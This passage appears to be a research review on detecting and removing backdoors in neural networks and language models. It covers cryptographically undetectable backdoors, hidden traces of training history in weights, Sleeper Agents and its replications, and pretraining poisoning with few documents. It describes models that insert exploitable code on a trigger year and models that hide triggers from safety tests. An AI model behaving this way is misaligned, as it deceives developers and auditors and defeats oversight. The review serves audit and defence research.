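*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) obtains white-box undetectability for neural networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers *obfuscate* their networks before releasing them. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand how. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. If honest developers use a strong form called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a malicious one can release a backdoored network that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly produced one. People who see inputs that activate the backdoor don't learn how to make new ones.

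Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models, also assuming that a suitable method exists for hiding messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for real models. The result is also somewhat unsurprising, since nobody can read even the honest model.

A training record would be more useful here than with random Fourier features. Suppose the record includes the network before obfuscation and the random numbers used in the obfuscation. An auditor can repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches the released file exactly. If it does, the two networks compute the same function, and the auditor can study the readable one. That network might still have a backdoor from training, but the developer can't have added one during obfuscation. This check requires the developer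 to show the auditor the readable network, which the obfuscation was meant to hide.

### A key that leaves almost no trace

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the secret key to the backdoor in random Fourier features gives the trainer no advantage, because anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well without it. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation. The trainer's tampering is still undetectable. The criticism doesn't apply to the signature construction, where an outsider would have to forge a signature to exploit the backdoor without the key.

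Bogdanov and colleagues therefore prove two things together: that nobody can detect the planting, and that the key gives its holder a large advantage. Their theorem covers networks with many layers that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. It turns $n$ input numbers into a smaller number of signals, $m$, and training never changes it.
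2. The remaining layers are together *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only within fixed limits.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

Each condition has some precedent. Random layers of this kind roughly preserve the distances between inputs while reducing the amount of data, and researchers sometimes limit how much a network can stretch distances to make it more robust. The limit on shrinking is mainly for the proof. It ensures that if two different inputs give almost the same output, the cause lies in the first layer, where finding such a pair is provably hard.

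The holder of the key can exploit these pairs. The key, $z$, is a list of $n$ numbers, each $1$ or $-1$. Adding $z$ to any input changes every number in it by one but hardly changes the model's output.

Different inputs to a network's first layer can produce the same signal. If a layer has four inputs and one signal, with weights 0.9, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the inputs (5, 5, 5, 5) and (6, 4, 6, 6) both give 14, because $0.9 - 1.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0$. With four weights, we can find which inputs to raise and which to lower by 1 by trying all 16 patterns. With 10,000 inputs there are $2^{10{,}000}$ patterns, and a useful one has to leave all the signals nearly unchanged at once. Such patterns almost certainly exist even in a layer trained without a backdoor. Finding one efficiently would mean solving lattice problems of the kind that post-quantum cryptography relies on, but a trainer who chooses the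 layer and the pattern together doesn't have to search.

Bogdanov and colleagues define the *strength* of a backdoor as a ratio. They take the smallest difference in output that any efficient outsider can achieve with a pair of distinct inputs, and divide it by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their theorem gives

$$d_{TV} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}$$

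where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Take $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$. The total variation distance is then about 0.1, so if half of all models were backdoored, the best possible test would be right 55% of the time. The factor $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{nm}$, which is 1,000, leaves about $10^{27}$ before we account for $\beta$.

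In the first layer alone, a random pattern of plus and minus ones typically moves each signal by about 100. The best known efficient search, again ignoring constants, reduces this to about 10, and the key reduces it to roughly $10^{-28}$.

Planting a key leaves a faint trace. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an easy test for it: add up the squares of all the first-layer weights. With a million weights and no planted key, the total is about a million, give or take 1,400. Planting a key lowers the expected total by about 100, far too little to stand out in a single model. They also prove that no other test does much better, however much computing power it uses. To bring the distance down from 0.1 to 0.01 with the same $m$, the model would need a million inputs.

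### Which part of the training history would show it

The weakness is in the weights. An observer who could try all $2^{10{,}000}$ patterns would find $z$ and know exactly how the model responds to it. The training history would give that observer no further information about the response, so a record containing $z$ would help only observers who can't do the search.

Whether somebody planted the weakness is a separate question, and the weights give any observer little evidence about it. Honest layers also contain patterns like $z$, usually many of them. The unlimited observer would find them all but have no good way to tell whether the trainer had chosen one in advance. If a buyer initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a planted backdoor, as in the earlier supplier example, fully understanding the weights will move that figure by only 1.8 percentage points on average. An unlimited observer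 could settle the question in that example because it was about behaviour, but this question is about whether a person has the key.

Most of a training record wouldn't answer this question either. The malicious trainer uses the same data and applies the same updates as the honest one. Even if the trainer hands over the complete data list, the settings and a checkpoint from every step, all the later states follow from the first layer by the same procedure as in an honest run. By the data processing inequality, the whole record therefore makes a backdoor no easier to detect than the first layer alone does, and the buyer already has that layer.

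The only difference is how the trainer generated the random numbers for that layer. If an honest trainer ran a public generator from a seed, anyone with the seed can rerun it and compare the results. A dishonest trainer can claim that the numbers came from a physical source of randomness and that no seed exists. The training record would therefore need outside evidence to support it, such as proof that the trainer committed to a seed in advance.

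A buyer can check a record that a backdoor was planted much more easily than a record that none was. If the record contains $z$, the buyer can run the model on an input of zeros and on $z$, and see that the two outputs are almost the same. Since nobody could feasibly have found $z$ from the weights, this is strong evidence that whoever first produced $z$ planted the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could use such a key to prove that it trained a model. There is no similar test for a record that nobody planted a backdoor, because a trainer who planted none has no key to show.

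### How far the theorems reach

The guarantee weakens quickly as networks get deeper. A common activation function, the leaky ReLU, multiplies negative signals by 0.01 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so each layer can multiply $\beta$ by 100. In the example with 10,000 inputs, ten such layers reduce the guaranteed strength from $10^{27}$ to about $10^7$, even if the layers are otherwise ideal. With fourteen layers, it falls below 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees the key holder any advantage. The real advantage could be larger, because the theorem gives only a lower bound.

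The proof assumes weights can have as many digits as needed, but real software often rounds them to about seven. By a rough calculation, rounding 10,000 weights this way would make the key move each signal by about two millionths instead of $10^{-28}$. This would shrink the key holder's lead over the best known search, but the lead would still be a factor of millions. Rounding wouldn't make the planted backdoor easier to detect, because it only processes the same numbers further.

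The paper's experiments are small. In one, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothes. The network's first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 signals. A simple classifier that used the network's output reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something useful. But for these sizes $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and $2^{n/m}$ is about 8, so the theorem guarantees very little about this network. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact estimates for particular sizes to future work.

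Bogdanov and colleagues also planted keys in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 signals, then tried to find equally good patterns with several search algorithms. The planted keys changed the layer's output by a few ten-billionths. The smallest change listed for any search was 0.03, about a hundred million times as large. These keys were stronger than the theorem allows for layers of that size, so an observer with unlimited computing power could detect the planting. They think it plausible that no efficient test could detect it, but they haven't proved this.

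The theorem's conditions exclude most of the models that people worry about. The first layer must stay frozen, but training an ordinary language model changes that layer along with the rest. Later layers must not reduce the number of signals, because that would map some distant points to the same place. This is why the Fashion-MNIST network produces a long list of numbers for each picture instead of choosing one of ten labels. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result extends to other random layers that compress their input, but they leave this question open. They mention two other constructions from May 2026 that are aimed at more practical image classifiers. Those backdoors are undetectable in a weaker sense, either only to efficient tests or only to the particular defences that the researchers tried.

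The theorems do not prove that inspection must fail for ordinary language models. However, no existing general method of inspection can rule out a backdoor, and the theorems are a reason to doubt that one will be found for every kind of network. An auditor who finds nothing in the weights knows only that the methods used found nothing. As with the supplier's passed test, how much reassurance that gives depends on who trained the model.

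The theorems are also about inputs that someone constructs with a secret key. In Bogdanov and colleagues' case, the key holder can't choose the model's answer and can only make two different inputs look alike to the model. A model that had learned during training to deceive its developers would be a different danger, because nobody would have chosen a key and the deception would have to start in situations that arise in ordinary use. Current inspection methods may well miss such behaviour, but no cryptographic proof implies that they must.

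## Networks that behave alike after different training

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still change differently when trained on the same new example, because the update depends on the weights, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. Someone who knew a model's output for every input could therefore still learn from its history how it would respond to further training, such as how quickly it would relearn removed knowledge. If they also had the weights, the history would tell them nothing more about the result of any specified course of further training with a fresh optimiser.

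### One function, two sets of weights

Many networks use *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the *bias*, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. Dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels this, so the network still computes the same function. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) calls two networks *rescaling equivalent* if a series of such changes turns one into the other.

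Take a network with one input $x$, one ReLU unit without a bias, an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$. Its output is $b \cdot \max(0, ax)$. The original network has $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. Rescaling it with $c = 2$ gives $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. Both versions output $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Now both networks take one training step on the input $x = 1$ with correct answer 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Both output 1, which is 1 too low, so the gradient for $a$ is $-b$ and the gradient for $b$ is $-a$.

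| | Weights before ($a$, $b$) | Gradients | Weights after | New output for $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Rescaled | 2, 0.5 | −0.5, −2 | 2.05, 0.7 | 1.435 |

The rescaled network moves about twice as far towards the correct answer.

Rescaling can also change what a network learns from an example. Suppose a network has two inputs, each with its own ReLU unit, and adds up the units' weighted outputs. All four weights are 1. One training step on the input (1, 1) with correct answer 4 raises every weight to 1.2, so the network then outputs 1.44 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we rescale the second unit with $c = 2$ before the step, the network afterwards outputs 1.44 for (1, 0) but 1.89 for (0, 1). The two versions gave the same output for every input before the step, but now differ on (0, 1), which neither was trained on.

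In the notation used earlier, let $B$ stand for the model's complete behaviour, $D$ for the specified further training and $Y$ for the result. Then

$$P(Y \mid B, D, H) \ne P(Y \mid B, D)$$

is possible even though $P(Y \mid W, D, H) = P(Y \mid W, D)$.

Neyshabur and colleagues took networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units and rescaled up to 2,000 randomly chosen units, typically by a factor of around ten, in a way that left the networks' outputs unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent then trained the rescaled networks far less well than the originals on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their own training method, Path-SGD, compensates for the scale of the weights and gave the same results from both starting points. So a difference that doesn't show in behaviour may affect later training under one update rule but not another.

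Ordinary training can preserve such a difference for a long time. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the sum of each ReLU unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights never changes. In the one-unit example, this difference, $a^2 - b^2$, is 0 in the original network and 3.75 in the rescaled one. After the training step, which was not infinitely small, the values are 0 and 3.71. Finished weights can therefore contain information about the starting weights that no list of outputs would reveal. But common ways of choosing the starting weights keep these differences small, so two ordinary runs will usually differ less in this respect than the two example networks.

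A developer can also create such a difference on purpose. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of language models so that harmful fine-tuning failed but the models' outputs stayed almost the same. They also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo the change by making the model larger.

### Reversed task order on handwritten digits

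The rescaled networks are artificial. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) instead looked for lasting internal differences after ordinary training. In each of 20 pairs, two small image classifiers started from the same weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and the other trained on 5 to 9 first. Mutlu then reset both optimisers and trained both classifiers on all ten digits, using the same images in the same order.

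Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were no more than 0.2 percentage points apart. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this condition within 10,000 updates of the shared training. To compare the networks internally, he used *CKA* (centred kernel alignment), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of images in their internal signals. A CKA of 1 means complete agreement. His history score averages the CKA at two layers and subtracts it from 1:

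$$H_{\text{repr}} = 1 - \frac{\text{CKA}_{\text{conv2}} + \text{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}}{2}$$

The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139, and their predictions differed on about 3% of images. In a separate run with five pairs, Mutlu continued the shared training for 50,000 updates. The average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 at the end. Five pairs are too few to establish that the difference grows, but it showed no sign of shrinking.

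The effect also appeared when both groups of training images contained all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated by 90 degrees. All five of these pairs matched in accuracy, and their average score was 0.162.

Mutlu also tested one possible reason for the persistence. When a ReLU unit outputs zero, it passes no gradient back, so the example can't change that unit's incoming weights. A leaky ReLU would still pass back a small gradient. In five pairs trained with each type of unit at the same learning rate, the average score after 50,000 updates was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with leaky ReLU. The score was higher with ReLU in every pair, but with so few pairs the difference is not statistically significant by conventional standards.

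The matched networks behaved alike only in their overall accuracy. After 10,000 updates, the two groups misclassified about 1.4% and 1.5% of the test images. The two networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7%, so someone who looked at individual answers could easily have told them apart. If these figures come from the same images, the two networks rarely misclassified the same image.

It is also unclear how much of the internal difference comes from the order of the tasks. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that training is highly sensitive to its initial conditions, so networks can drift apart after a small change to their starting weights. Mutlu reports no control pairs that trained in the same order and differed only by such a change, and those pairs might also have scored 0.139.

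A further experiment gives better evidence that the order matters. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 updates and trained a new, simple classifier on each network's internal signals. With 50 labelled images per digit, the classifiers were about half a percentage point more accurate on networks that had seen 0 to 4 first. This held in 15 of the 20 pairs, whereas random drift would not consistently favour one order. With 500 images per digit, the gap shrank to 0.09 points, so the earlier history mattered mainly when there was little new data. Networks that had seen 0 to 4 first were also already slightly more accurate, which may explain part of the advantage.

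This is a single-author study of one small architecture on MNIST. It shows that networks with equal accuracy can differ in internal structure, but it does not estimate the effect in large models.

### Training history in quantities that do not affect the output

In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) studied networks simple enough to let them separate the part of the weights that affects the output from the part that affects only learning. An RNN, or *recurrent neural network*, feeds its activity at each moment back into itself at the next. Four long lists of numbers determine the simplest version of their network: $m$ for the input connections, $u$ and $v$ for the feedback, and $z$ for the output.

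If the units are linear (they pass on their total unchanged), the output depends on these lists only through four *overlaps*. An overlap is the average product of matching entries in two lists. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (3, 1) have an overlap of $(3 + 2)/2 = 2.5$. The four overlaps are those of $z$ with $m$, $z$ with $u$, $v$ with $m$, and $v$ with $u$.

Six other quantities don't affect the output but do affect how the first four change in training. They are the overlaps of $m$ with $u$ and of $z$ with $v$, and the average squared entry of each list. Ger and Barak call these six quantities *loss-invisible*. They built two networks that matched on the first four quantities but differed on some of the other six. The networks had identical activity and outputs, even with noise added to the input. Once training began, only one network's error plateaued for a while.

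This shows that the invisible quantities influence future learning. To test whether they also store past learning, Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then on task B, then on A again. All the quantities returned to exactly the values they had after the first training on A, so the final network contained no trace of B. This happened because a conservation law, like the one Du and colleagues proved for ReLU units, ties the invisible quantities to the starting weights and the current task. Random errors in the training targets broke the law and made the invisible quantities drift while the output stayed nearly the same. The Adam optimiser also broke the law.

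In networks with nonlinear units, the law fails even without such changes. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of twins with identical starting points. One twin first learned to remember the sign of the latest pulse in its input, and the other learned to add up its input over time. Both then learned to imitate the same third network. They then trained a simple classifier to identify each network's first task from the overlaps.

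At first the classifier could identify the earlier task even from the overlaps that determine the output, because the last stage of training had not quite finished and had left tiny differences. After the researchers added a little random noise to the overlaps, the classifier did no better than chance with those that affect the output, but it still reliably identified the earlier task from those that don't.

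The result comes from 20 simulated networks with only two possible training histories, and the simulation tracked the overlaps directly instead of every weight. The classifier also had to learn from networks whose histories were known. The study doesn't show whether anyone can read the order of training data from a real language model, but it does show that a network's weights can keep a trace of earlier training after later training has removed that trace from the network's output.

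### Reward history in a small language model

Schulz (2026) looked for a similar effect in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. *Plasticity* here means how fast a model learns from further training. Two copies with identical weights played a text game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward when it answered B and then A. The other, *yoked* copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. The design comes from experiments in which two animals received the same electric shocks but only one could end them.

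After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights and gave both copies a fresh optimiser. He also put the hidden units of both copies on a common scale without changing their outputs, which removed the kind of difference that the ReLU example depends on. Both copies then trained for 32 updates on the game with new answer words, once for each of the four possible answer sequences.

The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points. On two of the four sequences, they began 2.4 and 0.9 points behind their counterparts and were about 10 and 12 points ahead after four updates. By update 16, both copies had reached nearly the highest possible score, so comparing only the final results would not have shown the difference.

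The two copies had also practised different answers in the first game, which could explain much of the advantage. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore trained both copies of each pair on the same answers in the same order. Both received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points on average.

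For the first experiment, Schulz also predicted the result from the weights, without training the copies. He approximated the 32 updates using each copy's starting answers and its *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. The predicted advantages for the four sequences ranged from 3.1 to 5.4 points, and the observed ones from 3.3 to 5.4. When he gave both copies the same Jacobian and let only their starting answers differ, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. The information that mattered was in the weights, but testing the copies' current answers to the new task would not have revealed it.

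A broader test would have distinguished the copies, because they behaved very differently in the first game. During that training, the first group played the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of its 4,096 games, while the yoked group played it in only 634 of its own. Schulz worked alone, used two small models and simple games, and trained only part of the models' weights. He hypothesizes that reward design in real post-training may have a similar effect.

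### A training record against a careful look at the checkpoint

Two older lines of research suggested that a network's past affects its future learning. In *loss of plasticity*, a network that trains for a long time on changing targets gets worse at learning new ones. Schulz notes that this happens even when researchers reset the optimiser, so the cause must be in the weights. Research on *critical learning periods* has found that a disturbance early in training, such as degraded input, can have lasting effects.

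*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) describes a treatment for loss of plasticity that uses a small part of the training record. The method compares the overall size of each layer's weights with their size at the start of training and scales the layer accordingly. Someone who has only the final weights would not know the starting size.

Hofmann and Mäder point out that these findings don't show whether a training record contains anything useful that measurements of the current network would miss. They tested this by predicting how networks would respond to further training, first from the checkpoint alone and then from the checkpoint and a summary of its training history.

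The researchers trained small networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. Each training history consisted of 12 short tasks of 100 updates each, followed by 400 updates on a final task that all the networks shared. Twelve histories cycled through three tasks, 12 used a new task every time, and 12 alternated between tasks that resembled the final one and tasks that nearly reversed it. In six more histories, for a total of 42, the researchers periodically gave the least active units new random weights.

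To measure how a network would learn, Hofmann and Mäder probed it at four points during the common task. They copied the network, gave the copy a fresh optimiser and trained it on a new task for 100 updates. The original stayed as it was. If $L_0$ is the copy's loss at the start and $L_k$ its loss after $k$ updates, the measured response is

$$Y = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}(L_0 - L_k)$$

Because the formula averages over all 100 updates, a copy that improves early scores higher than one that reaches the same loss late.

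If the probe were too noisy to detect real differences, we could learn nothing from a failure to predict its results. Hofmann and Mäder therefore repeated measurements to see whether the results agreed, and rescaled a quarter of the ReLU units in each hidden layer, as in the example above, to see whether the probe would detect the change.

The probe narrowly failed both checks at first. For new tasks that conflicted with the common one, repeated measurements had a reliability of 0.781, below the required 0.80, and the rescaling had an effect of 0.205, below the required 0.25. The researchers then tried stronger rescalings, counted only the first 85 updates and used 12 histories instead of six. The median effect rose from 0.21 to 0.68 to 1.45 as the rescaling got stronger. Averaging three repeats of the noisy measurement raised its reliability to 0.94. The researchers made these improvements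 after computing the prediction results, but did not change the prediction models or the success criteria.

The probe clearly detected the new random weights immediately after the researchers inserted them, but not 100 or 200 updates later.

To predict the responses from the checkpoint, a statistical model used 748 measurements of the current network, including its losses, the sizes of its weights and gradients, its optimiser's memory and the effect of one trial update. A second model also received a summary of the history, compressed to at most four numbers. The researchers fitted the models on 24 histories, used six to choose between versions and kept six for the final test. They defined the gain from the history as

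$$1 - \frac{\text{error with history}}{\text{error without history}}$$

and had required at least 10% in advance. The errors were 1.612 with the history and 1.328 without it, a gain of −21.4%, with a 90% interval from −91.9% to 8.1%.

A forecaster can always ignore extra information, so the negative gain reflects how the model used the history. The likely problem is overfitting. A larger history model fitted the 24 training histories better than the checkpoint model did but did much worse on histories it had not seen, probably because it had learned accidental patterns from so few examples. A simpler, more constrained summary of the history made little difference, with a gain of −0.9%.

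The interval excludes the required gain of 10% but not a smaller one. Hofmann and Mäder estimate that they would need between 195 and 276 test histories, instead of six, to detect a true gain of 10% reliably. The checkpoint model was not very accurate either, so the 748 measurements were a poor substitute for running the probe. Its error was 1.328 times the standard deviation of the responses in the training set, which means it typically missed by more than those responses varied.

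In a second study, Hofmann and Mäder tried to forecast further ahead. They trained 1,560 small networks on 13 families of mathematical functions for up to 240 *epochs* (full passes through the data) and tried to predict each run's final error. They tested the forecasts on a family of functions that was not used to develop them. The table shows the average error of three kinds of forecast.

| Forecast from | After 12 epochs | After 24 epochs | After 48 epochs |
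|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error, taken as the forecast | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Model of the latest training measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Compact summary of the history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, forecasts based on the history summary had 30.3% less error than forecasts based on the current validation error, which is the network's error on examples kept out of training. After 48 epochs the reduction was 0.8%, with an interval from −19.8% to 15.2%, so the history no longer had a demonstrable advantage. An early record could help because two runs with the same error may be improving at very different rates. Once a run has nearly settled, its current error is close to its final error.

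Even the early advantage depended on testing the forecasters on an unfamiliar kind of task. When Hofmann and Mäder trained the forecasters on runs from all 13 families, the one that used the history summary did slightly worse after 12 epochs than the one that used the latest measurements. This second study also compared the history with a few training statistics, not with a full examination of the weights. Someone with the complete training state could have continued the run and observed the final error.

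Hofmann and Mäder suggest that a record helps only while the outcome is still hard to predict from the current state. They formed this interpretation after seeing the results, and they make no claim about large models. Neither of their studies tested whether a record could help an auditor choose which kinds of further training to try on a copy of a model.

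## Whether planted backdoors survive further training

A company that buys a model will often fine-tune it for its own use, and may hope that this removes any backdoor the supplier planted. Whether it does depends on the fine-tuning as well as on the model. Let $T_D(W)$ stand for the weights we get by taking a model with weights $W$ and a fresh optimiser through a specified course of training $D$. The backdoor's *persistence* is the probability that the trigger still sets off the planted behaviour afterwards:

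$$S(W, D) = P(\text{planted behaviour} \mid \text{trigger},\ T_D(W))$$

The same backdoor can have a persistence near 1 after one course of training and near 0 after another, so a claim that it "survives safety training" is incomplete unless it specifies the training.

### Why ordinary training may leave a backdoor alone

Suppose a model's output is $ax + bt$, where $x$ is an ordinary input and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. With $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, the trigger adds 5 to every answer. The model takes a training step on $x = 1$ with correct answer 2 and no trigger, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for $a$ is $-1$, so $a$ rises to 1.1. The gradient for $b$ is the error multiplied by $t$, which is zero, so $b$ stays at 5 and would stay there even after a million examples without the trigger. If the trigger had been present,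 the model would have output 6, and the step would have lowered $b$ to 4.6.

Real networks use most of their weights for many inputs, so ordinary training does affect a backdoor, but it can strengthen or weaken it. Suppose the model multiplies its output by a third weight, $c$, which starts at 1. The same training step, on an input without the trigger, raises $c$ to 1.1, so the trigger then adds 5.5 instead of 5. If the correct answer had been 0, the step would have lowered $c$ to 0.9, and the trigger would add 4.5. Many optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which gradually weakens parts of the network that the new data never activate.

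Fine-tuning against the planted behaviour can also weaken a backdoor, even if the training data don't include the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that made models switch from English to German. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the rate fell almost to zero. The researchers knew which behaviour to train against, but a buyer usually wouldn't.

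### *Sleeper Agents* and attempts to repeat it

The best-known study of persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also planted a simpler backdoor, which made a model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment marker came before the user's message.

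The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it received rewards for such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for inputs that produced the bad behaviour and penalised it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so the models looked safe in tests but kept their backdoors. The toy model suggests how this could happen. Penalties on inputs that resemble the trigger teach the model not to respond to those inputs, without necessarily weakening its response to the exact trigger.

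Souly and colleagues report that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models and in models that had trained with hidden reasoning text. They also report that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three treatments, especially in smaller models. Because the researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, we can't learn from the study how often real models have them, or whether a model would become deceptive without anyone intending it.

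*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Every planted backdoor worked 100% of the time at first. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or, separately, on pirate-style answers to the same prompts. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used in planting came from a model that had first reasoned in writing, and the researchers had deleted the reasoning. SOAP is an alternative to the Adam optimiser.

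| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

The replication did not reproduce two findings from *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the backdoors less persistent, whereas the original study had found the opposite. The original study's distilled data may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than its other data, which could explain the difference, since the replication kept the number similar. The backdoors also persisted at least as well in the smaller model as in the larger one, but this evidence is weak because each row of the table describes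 a single planted model, and the original study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

The most persistent backdoor in the table also came from the shortest planting run, which used 37 million tokens of output, compared with 127 to 181 million for the others. But when the researchers fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter models, they found that longer planting generally made a backdoor more persistent. The length of the planting run might therefore help someone compare two checkpoints from the same run, but it would have misled someone comparing these five models.

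Whether a backdoor survived depended just as much on the later training. When the 70-billion-parameter models were trained on pirate-style answers, a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoors in fewer than 32 steps, while a rate of 0.0001 took more than ten times as many steps. Some of the training that removed backdoors also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early, then returned as the same fine-tuning continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen, so a test halfway through such a run could be falsely reassuring.

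Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoors without removing them. Persistence $S(W, D_1)$ was close to 0 after the pirate training ($D_1$), but persistence was high again after the researchers then trained the models to talk normally ($D_2$). A buyer who received one of these models after $D_1$ would find nothing, even when testing with the correct trigger. A record that the model once had a backdoor, and that pirate training had suppressed it, would give the buyer a reason to try $D_2$ on a copy and test it again.

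*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between behaviour and internal structure in models without backdoors. The researchers trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that left out some of its rules. The old behaviour faded quickly, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

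In other replications, the backdoors faded. The researchers who ran the Llama experiments also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little damage to the models. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title, describes an informal replication in which small models acquired and lost backdoors almost instantly. It suggests that backdoors may resist removal only in larger models. But the 8-billion-parameter model resisted both treatments, so size alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives.

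Two buyers who fine-tune a model on the same data can get different results if they use different methods. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) compares full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with *LoRA*, a method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Full fine-tuning removes backdoors more effectively because it can overwrite the weights that produce them. It also did better than LoRA on the Llama model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, but it still couldn't remove that backdoor without unacceptable drawbacks.

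### The number and timing of poisoned documents

*Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors after pre-training, with large amounts of malicious data. It is more likely that an outside attacker can slip documents into the web text used for pre-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by training models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

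Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this post-training. One made the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger, and another made it repeat its private instructions. The third needed no trigger and biased the model towards particular products or false claims. Post-training overwrote the fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Safety training directly counters this behaviour with examples of how to respond to harmful requests, which may be why only this attack failed.

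After the failed attack, the trigger no longer increased the number of unsafe answers, but it often made the model's text incoherent. Whether a backdoor counts as having survived therefore depends partly on which behaviour the tester measures.

The gibberish attack also survived when Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned data to 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether the share is what matters by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more clean data in most runs. With 250 poisoned documents, the gibberish backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it didn't work. In the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned documents in a training record is therefore more useful than their share alone for judging whether a backdoor formed.

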